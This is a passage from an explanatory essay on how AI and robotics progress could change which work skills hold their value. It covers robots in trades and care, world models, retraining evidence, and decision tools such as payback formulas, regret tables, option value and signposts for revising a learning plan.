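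The factory trial and the simulation were both far more predictable than a building site or a hospital ward. The brackets were rigid, the bins stayed in place and the order of work was known in advance. A plumber in an old house may find a pipe that isn't on any plan, have to work lying down with one arm inside a cupboard, and flood the flat below with one bad joint. On a ward, nearly everything a robot would handle is soft, including the bedding and the patients. A 4% failure rate is a nuisance when handling brackets, but with patients it would mean dropping or hurting one in 25.

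Long jobs also require a robot to recover from its mistakes. If refitting a bathroom takes 100 steps and a robot gets each right 96% of the time, it finishes without a mistake about 2% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it finishes with no unrepaired mistakes about 67% of the time. People often make mistakes in such work too, and much of a tradesperson's skill is noticing them before the wall is closed.

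Robots can affect the trades without working on building sites, because builders can move work into factories that use robots. A factory can assemble a complete bathroom under controlled conditions and send it to a new block of flats. For plumbers, installing identical bathrooms in new buildings is therefore more exposed to automation than tracing leaks in old ones. Warehouse picking, simple assembly and commercial laundry are even more exposed.

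The number of robots limits how much of this can happen by 2030. Suppose manufacturers deliver 100,000 general-purpose robots in 2027 and double their output every year. By the end of 2030 they would have delivered 1.5 million, compared with the hundreds of millions of people who do manual work. Software can spread faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google's July models adapt to a new machine in a few hours, so a breakthrough could improve most existing robots within weeks.

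An apprentice who qualifies in 2030 would probably find plenty of work at first, but would expect to work into the 2070s. If robots catch up during that career, the skills that become more valuable would be repairing robots, laying out workplaces so that they can move safely, certifying their work and taking over jobs they fail to finish. Experienced tradespeople are well placed to do the certifying and the taking over.

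### World models overtake language models

The changes described so far could all happen with language models at the centre of AI. Some researchers expect a different kind of model to replace them. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models. A world model learns to predict how an environment changes, and in particular how it would change after a given action:

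$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. To carry a full cup across a room, the system simulates many sequences of movements with the model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement and observes the state again.

One argument for world models is that video shows physical details that text usually leaves out, such as how a wet plate slips or a sleeve catches on a door handle. A system with a good model of its surroundings can also rehearse actions without breaking anything, which saves time when each real attempt takes minutes. Hobbs and colleagues consider world models promising for robots because the models combine perception, interaction and reasoning.

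The main technical difficulty is that small errors build up, because the model feeds each prediction into the next. If each predicted step has a 98% chance of being accurate enough, a sequence of 50 steps has only a 36% chance of staying accurate enough throughout.

Models that learn to predict their environment work well where instruments measure it thoroughly. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of the measures in its evaluation. However, it only predicts and doesn't choose actions. Results with robots are more modest. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robots that picked up and moved objects in unfamiliar laboratories, with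 success rates of 65% to 80%. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a world that a user can walk around in, but the world stays consistent for only a few minutes.

Language models have since taken the lead on Playground's robot index, so current evidence suggests that world models will not soon replace them as the leading approach. The two approaches may also merge. A language model could use a world model to test its plans, as an engineer uses a simulator, and users might never know which of the two produced a given result.

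If world models did become the main approach, they would expose to automation people whose work is predicting physical change, such as engineers who estimate where a bracket will crack and chemical plant operators who know what a rising temperature will do in twenty minutes. People who run experiments, install sensors and check predictions against reality would gain, because the quality of a world model's measurements limits its accuracy.

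Language skills would not regain their value if a new kind of model emerged, because the old models could still write contracts and code. Unlike a failure of AI to learn on the job, a new kind of model can expose more skills to automation but protects hardly any. People whose expertise is in the quirks of language models, such as which instructions a particular model tends to ignore, would also lose out.

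### Plumbing and negotiation at the same speed

AI improves by about the same amount in the OECD's two variants of continuing progress, but it gains different abilities in each, so different workers are exposed. In Forgetful AI, a union negotiator keeps an advantage from remembering who conceded what in the last three rounds, while robots slowly begin to take on tasks outside factories and warehouses, including some that a plumber might do. In Digital-only AI, robots remain about where they were in 2024, so the plumber has little to fear, but AI has the memory and reasoning to prepare a negotiation and perhaps to conduct it.

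The table applies the same reasoning to six skills. Each column assumes that only one change happens and that AI otherwise keeps improving steadily.

| Skill | Progress stays in checkable work | AI learns on the job | Robots catch up | World models take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding to a clear specification | exposed | exposed, even in old systems | exposed | exposed |
| Negotiation | safer, since a good deal may take years to judge | exposed, since AI remembers each side's history | safer | safer, unless the models also predict people well |
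| Knowing one workplace | safer | exposed | safer in offices | safer |
| Plumbing repairs | safer | safer, since the work needs hands | exposed, new buildings first | exposed once robots use the models |
| Hands-on nursing | safer | notes and handovers exposed, care safer | exposed, but later than plumbing | exposed once robots use the models |
| Predicting how a design will behave | exposed where software can test it | exposed where a firm has good records | mostly safer | exposed |

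"Safer" means safer than the same skill would be under the other changes. Negotiating a price with a stranger, for instance, is more exposed in the first column than the table shows, because a program can score the result immediately.

The changes can also happen together, in which case the protections listed in separate columns may fail. A plumber who has looked after the same apartment block for 15 years has two advantages over AI, being able to reach the pipes and remembering earlier repairs. Better robots would remove only the first advantage and continual learning only the second, but a robot that learned the building as it worked would remove both.

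## Choosing what to learn when the path is unknown

People have to choose a course or an apprenticeship before they know which of these changes will happen. Forecasters who study AI full time still differ by decades, so a student can't decide by finding the right forecast. Students can use several methods to compare their choices without knowing which forecast is right. The examples use invented numbers, which readers are meant to replace with their own.

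### How long a skill must last to pay for itself

Suppose a skill raises a person's pay by $P$ dollars a year, and each year there is a chance $h$ that this extra pay disappears for good, perhaps because AI learns the skill. Money that arrives later is worth less now, by a discount rate $r$ per year. If the extra pay arrives at the end of each year and the first year's is certain, the skill is worth

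$$V = \frac{P}{r+h}$$

In an invented example, a $40,000 course raises a student's pay by $10,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra pay is worth $10{,}000/(0.05+h)$, where $h$ is the yearly chance of losing it. The course breaks even when $h$ is 20%, which means that the extra pay lasts five years on average. The student only needs to know whether $h$ is above or below 20%, not the year in which AI will master the skill.

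Long courses carry a further risk, because AI can learn the skill while the student is still studying. With $T$ years of study and a cost of $C$, including lost pay, the net gain is

$$\frac{P}{r+h}\left(\frac{1-h}{1+r}\right)^{T} - C$$

The table compares a six-month course with a four-year degree from 2027 to 2031. In this invented example, the course costs $15,000 and adds $10,000 a year to earnings, while the degree costs $100,000 and adds $30,000 a year.

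| Yearly chance of losing the extra pay | Net gain from the course | Net gain from the degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $123,000 | $225,000 |
| 5% | $80,000 | $101,000 |
| 10% | $47,000 | $8,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | −$60,000 |

The degree is the better choice only if $h$ is below about 6%, and it loses money if $h$ is above about 11%. The course loses money only if $h$ is above 44%. But $h$ may differ between the two, since a degree usually teaches many skills and AI may not learn them all at once.

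In the past, the extra pay from technical degrees faded slowly. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) found that American computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers and 33% more at age 50. The extra pay therefore shrank by just over 1% a year, far below the 11% at which the invented degree loses money. The data are from 2009 to 2017, before AI could write code, but they show how much faster the extra pay would have to shrink for such a degree to lose money.

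AI tutors also make some courses cheaper, which can be a sign that the skills they teach are losing value. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) presents an economic model in which schools teach too much of the skills that AI makes easier to learn, because AI also lowers what employers pay for them. Coding is its main example. Suppose AI halves the price of the $40,000 course, but $h$ rises from 10% to 30%. The net gain then falls from about $27,000 to $9,000.

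### Whether retraining works

The payback formula assumes that a course raises pay, and many courses don't. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviews large American public programmes. In a randomised trial from 1987 to 1992, participants had no significant gain in employment or earnings. A later national trial found that personal job counselling helped, but the training itself brought no gain within 30 months. Jacobs also cites poor results from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. However, the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* cites recent research with more detailed data that found positive returns from that programme.

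Short programmes that train people for one industry and work closely with its employers have done better. Per Scholas in New York offers 15 weeks of training in information technology at a cost of about $8,000 per person. In a randomised trial of 700 people, the programme raised earnings by about $42,000 over ten years, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the long-term follow-up.

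The gain was over $5,000 a year in years 7 and 8, but only $2,486 and $1,971 in the next two years, neither statistically significant. Participants' earnings still rose by 1% between years 8 and 9, but the comparison group's rose by 10%. The gain may also have shrunk by chance. Either way, the programme had already paid for itself several times over. At a 5% discount rate, a course that costs $8,000 and raises earnings by $5,000 a year breaks even at an $h$ of 57%.

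Other programmes have had lasting effects too:

- Year Up costs $23,135 per person and raised earnings by $38,484 over five years, according to the research centre J-PAL. J-PAL calls this a net gain of $1.66 per dollar, but after subtracting the cost it is 66 cents. Arnold Ventures (2026) puts the gain in the seventh year at 30%.
- Project QUEST in Texas raised earnings by 20% in the ninth year and 15% in the eleventh, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*, though the second result is less certain.
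- Apprenticeships in Côte d'Ivoire that combined work with classes raised young people's earnings by 14% to 20% two to five years after they finished, as Crépon, Lestant and Premand found in *From Training to Earning*.

These results are hard to replicate. Per Scholas was one of four providers in a single demonstration project, and the research organisation MDRC found no significant effect on average earnings in 2017 and 2018 at the other three. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) attributes the gains to getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. The programmes also screen applicants, so people they would have turned away can't expect the same result. It makes sense to ask which employers hire a course's graduates, and into what jobs, before paying for it.

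Few of these studies concern people whose jobs AI threatens. The two closest both use records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main source of public money for retraining in the United States, and seem to disagree. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed 23 million periods of participation. Afterwards, 45% of participants worked in the same industry as before and 27% in the same occupation. Apprenticeships had the best results, and older participants succeeded less often.

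*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. The study compared people who had trained with similar people who had received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations.

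The studies conflict partly because they count different people. Only about 5% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's study received any training, so its totals mostly describe people who had job search help. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine the work was, which is a poor guide to AI exposure. The most common new job among those who trained was truck driving, at 16%, and self-driving vehicles could make that a bad choice by the 2030s.

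Neither study can rule out that the people who chose training were already more determined. The exposed workers were also mostly in modestly paid jobs. Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the most common jobs. A lawyer or a programmer has more pay to lose and might gain nothing from changing occupation.

### Whether general skills outlast specific ones

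Students often hear that they should learn general skills because specific ones go out of date. The best-known support for this advice is *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015), which used 1990s surveys of men in 11 countries. Young men with a vocational education were more likely to have a job than those with a general education, but this advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed, most clearly in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, which rely heavily on apprenticeships.

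The researchers found the same pattern in German data after leaving out occupations that depend on physical strength, in case older manual workers had stopped work earlier because their bodies were worn out. They also looked at Austrian plant closures, in which everyone lost their job at once, because some men might have preferred to retire early. Blue-collar workers found work more easily than white-collar workers when young and less easily after 50. One likely reason is that people with a general education received more training later in their careers.

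Finnish evidence points the other way. Silliman and Virtanen (2022) compared applicants who narrowly got into vocational secondary schools with those who narrowly missed out, so the two groups were very similar. The vocational students earned more until at least their mid-thirties and were unlikely to earn less over their lifetimes. They were no more likely to work in jobs at risk of automation.

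The Finnish study isolates the effect of schooling better, but it had to estimate what happens after people's mid-thirties, the period in which Hanushek and colleagues found the reversal. However, the oldest men in Hanushek and colleagues' data left school in the 1940s and 1950s. For someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, a dollar lost at 55 is worth less than a quarter of a dollar gained at 25, so an early advantage can outweigh a later reversal.

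Generative AI may also have changed which kind of knowledge goes out of date first. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, the pay advantage from early years of experience has grown, while the advantages from extra schooling and later years of experience have shrunk. Practice may be holding its value better than textbook knowledge, as the American payroll study also suggested.

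Learners don't have to choose entirely between general and specific skills, because some specific skills build on general ones. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, studied 70 million job changes and found that specialised skills of this kind pay more and are less likely to be automated. Statistics, for example, is useful by itself and also makes it possible to learn drug trial design. It is sensible to learn the general skill first and then specialise through real work. Specialised skills without such a foundation, such as knowing the menus of one program, warrant caution.

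### Choosing the smallest regret

The payback formula applies to one skill at a time. To compare several skills across several futures, one can calculate how far each skill's payoff falls below the best payoff in each future. Economists call this shortfall regret. The next table uses invented payoffs from 0 to 10. In the last column, robots become capable while AI in offices improves slowly.

| Choice | Fast progress | Slow progress | Capable robots |
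|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised execution skill, such as coding to a specification | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Field knowledge combined with supervising AI | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Manual trade | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If progress is fast, the best choice is the trade, with a payoff of 7. Someone who learned to code to a specification gets 0, so their regret is 7. Repeating this for every cell gives:

| Choice | Fast progress | Slow progress | Capable robots | Largest regret |
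|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised execution skill | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Field knowledge and supervising AI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Manual trade | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Combining knowledge of a field with skill in supervising AI is the safest choice, although it isn't the best in any of the three futures. The Government Office for Science wants officials to use its scenarios partly to make this kind of choice, by identifying "robust actions".

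The result depends heavily on the payoff of 4. If fast progress left human supervisors with nothing to add, that payoff would be 0, the regret would rise to 7, and all three choices would tie. The table therefore offers little reassurance to someone who expects AI to outperform the experts by 2030.

The method can also behave strangely, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose a college adds a course in robot repair that has a payoff of 14 if robots become capable and 0 otherwise. The course's largest regret is 10, so nobody using this method would take it. But it raises the best payoff in the last column, which raises the largest regret of the combined choice to 8. The largest regret of the execution skill stays at 7, so that skill becomes the recommended choice.

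A more serious objection is that regret ignores likelihood, so capable robots count fully even if their chance is only 1%. Averaging the payoffs by probability avoids this, but it requires the probabilities that people don't agree on. With the numbers in the table, the combined choice has a higher average than the execution skill if the chance of fast progress is above one third. The trade overtakes it only when that chance reaches about 57% to 63%, depending on how likely capable robots are.

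Someone who puts the chance of fast AI progress at 40% and a friend who puts it at 55% should make the same choice about what to learn. Only people with more extreme views need to settle their disagreement before enrolling, and for them the average outcome of each option is a better guide than how much they might regret choosing it.

### Small steps, and the cost of waiting

A person who takes a small step first can stop if the outlook gets worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $40,000 qualification is worth $80,000 if progress is slow and $10,000 if it is fast, and that both are equally likely. Enrolling at once gains $5,000 on average. Alternatively, the person takes a $3,000 introductory module, learns by the end of it which way progress is going, and enrols only if it is slow. The average gain is then

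$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(80{,}000 - 40{,}000) - 3{,}000 = 17{,}000$$

The extra $12,000 is the option value, or the value of being able to decide later. It grows with uncertainty. If the qualification were worth either $90,000 or nothing, enrolling at once would still gain $5,000 on average, but starting with the module would gain $22,000. The good outcome would pay more, while the most the person could lose would still be $3,000.

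However, enrolling at once would be better if starting later reduced the qualification's value by more than $24,000 in the slow case. A loss that large can easily happen when an employer is taking on apprentices only this year, or when juniors are becoming harder to place. It also happens late in a career, because someone with eight working years left loses an eighth of the benefit with each year of delay.

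Waiting also has no value if nothing becomes clearer in the meantime. In the example, taking a module that reveals nothing about the pace of progress reduces the gain from $5,000 to $2,000. Three months is seldom long enough to learn much about where AI is heading, but a year or two may be.

Students who want a long degree can still get some of this flexibility by choosing one that awards a recognised qualification after two years, taking first-year subjects that several degrees accept, or working part-time in the field while they study. The net gains in the table above assume that students finish whatever happens, so they understate the gain from a degree that is easy to leave.

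### Testing "no-regret" advice

The World Economic Forum lists nine "no-regret" strategies supposed to help businesses in all four of its scenarios. Taken strictly, "no-regret" is a high standard, since even the safest choice in the example above has a regret of 3. The Forum's own scenarios can be used to test whether the strategies meet it.

| Strategy | Does it hold on every path? |
|---|---|
| Start with small, low-risk experiments and expand what works | Mostly, because failures stay cheap, though a cautious firm can fall behind if progress is fast |
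| Invest in data governance and infrastructure | Yes for accurate, well-organised records, but a large system could be wasted in Stalled Progress, where overcommitting to technology is a top risk |
| Invest in collaboration between people and AI | No, because chances for people to complement AI are "drying out by 2030" in The Age of Displacement |
| Strengthen trust in new technologies | No, because relying too much on AI is a top risk in two of the scenarios |
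| Have older workers learn from younger ones, who know AI better | Only where firms still hire young people, and two scenarios narrow their way in |
| Align technology and talent strategies | Too vague to fail |
| Anticipate talent needs | Too vague to fail, and it requires the forecast that firms lack |
| Prepare for different effects across occupations and markets | Too vague to fail |
| Use strategic partnerships | Too vague to fail |

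To spot advice that is too vague to use, readers can ask what a person who followed it would do differently right away, and what could later prove it wrong. "Be adaptable" fails this test, while "Spend no more than $3,000 before you have done a month of the work" passes.

Of the nine strategies, small experiments carry over best to individuals. The list leaves out building up financial reserves, which the Forum recommends to businesses for Stalled Progress and which would also help individuals. Savings that cover six months of living costs let a person retrain after a layoff, wait for a better offer or leave a course that is no longer useful. The savings earn less than a good investment would, so a person might still regret holding them, but the lost return is small on every path.

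### Signs that should change a plan

People can revise a plan more easily if they decide in advance what would justify a change. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen to distinguish one path of AI progress from another.

| Sign and latest reading | Threshold | Source to watch | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's 50% time horizon (12 hours in February 2026) | above 500 hours or below 100 by the end of 2027 | METR | above: prefer short courses; below: long training is safer |
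| AI's work in a realistic office trial (no model met the employee standard in November 2026) | a model meets the standard on half of the tasks | Epoch AI | move from producing drafts to setting goals and dealing with clients |
| Gap in young Americans' employment between more and less exposed jobs (19% in June 2026) | above 25%, and clearly visible in national surveys too | updates of the ADP payroll study | get a job offer or placement before paying for a course that leads to junior office work |
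| Businesses expanding their use of AI agents (23% in 2025) | above 50% | McKinsey's yearly AI survey, which the Forum uses | expect employers to hand tasks to AI sooner, and use a higher $h$ |
| Hardest tasks on real robots (the best language model succeeds at 10%) | above 50% by the end of 2027 | Playground's robot index | within the trades, prefer repairs in old buildings to new installations |
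| Need for a licensed person's signature | a regulator accepts AI's work without one | the regulator of the profession | stop counting on the licence for protection |

The time horizon thresholds come from the formulas for extending trends. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 540 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and about 106 hours if it doubled every seven. A reading between 100 and 500 hours is therefore no reason to change a learning plan.

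Reacting to every alarm would waste effort. If each of the six signs had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the alarms were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one false alarm but only an 11% chance of two or more. It is therefore reasonable to respond to one alarm by looking more closely, perhaps through a short course or a conversation with people in the field, and to change direction only if a second sign supports it or the first persists for another year. A change in licensing law is an exception, because the text of the law leaves little doubt about whether the change has happened.
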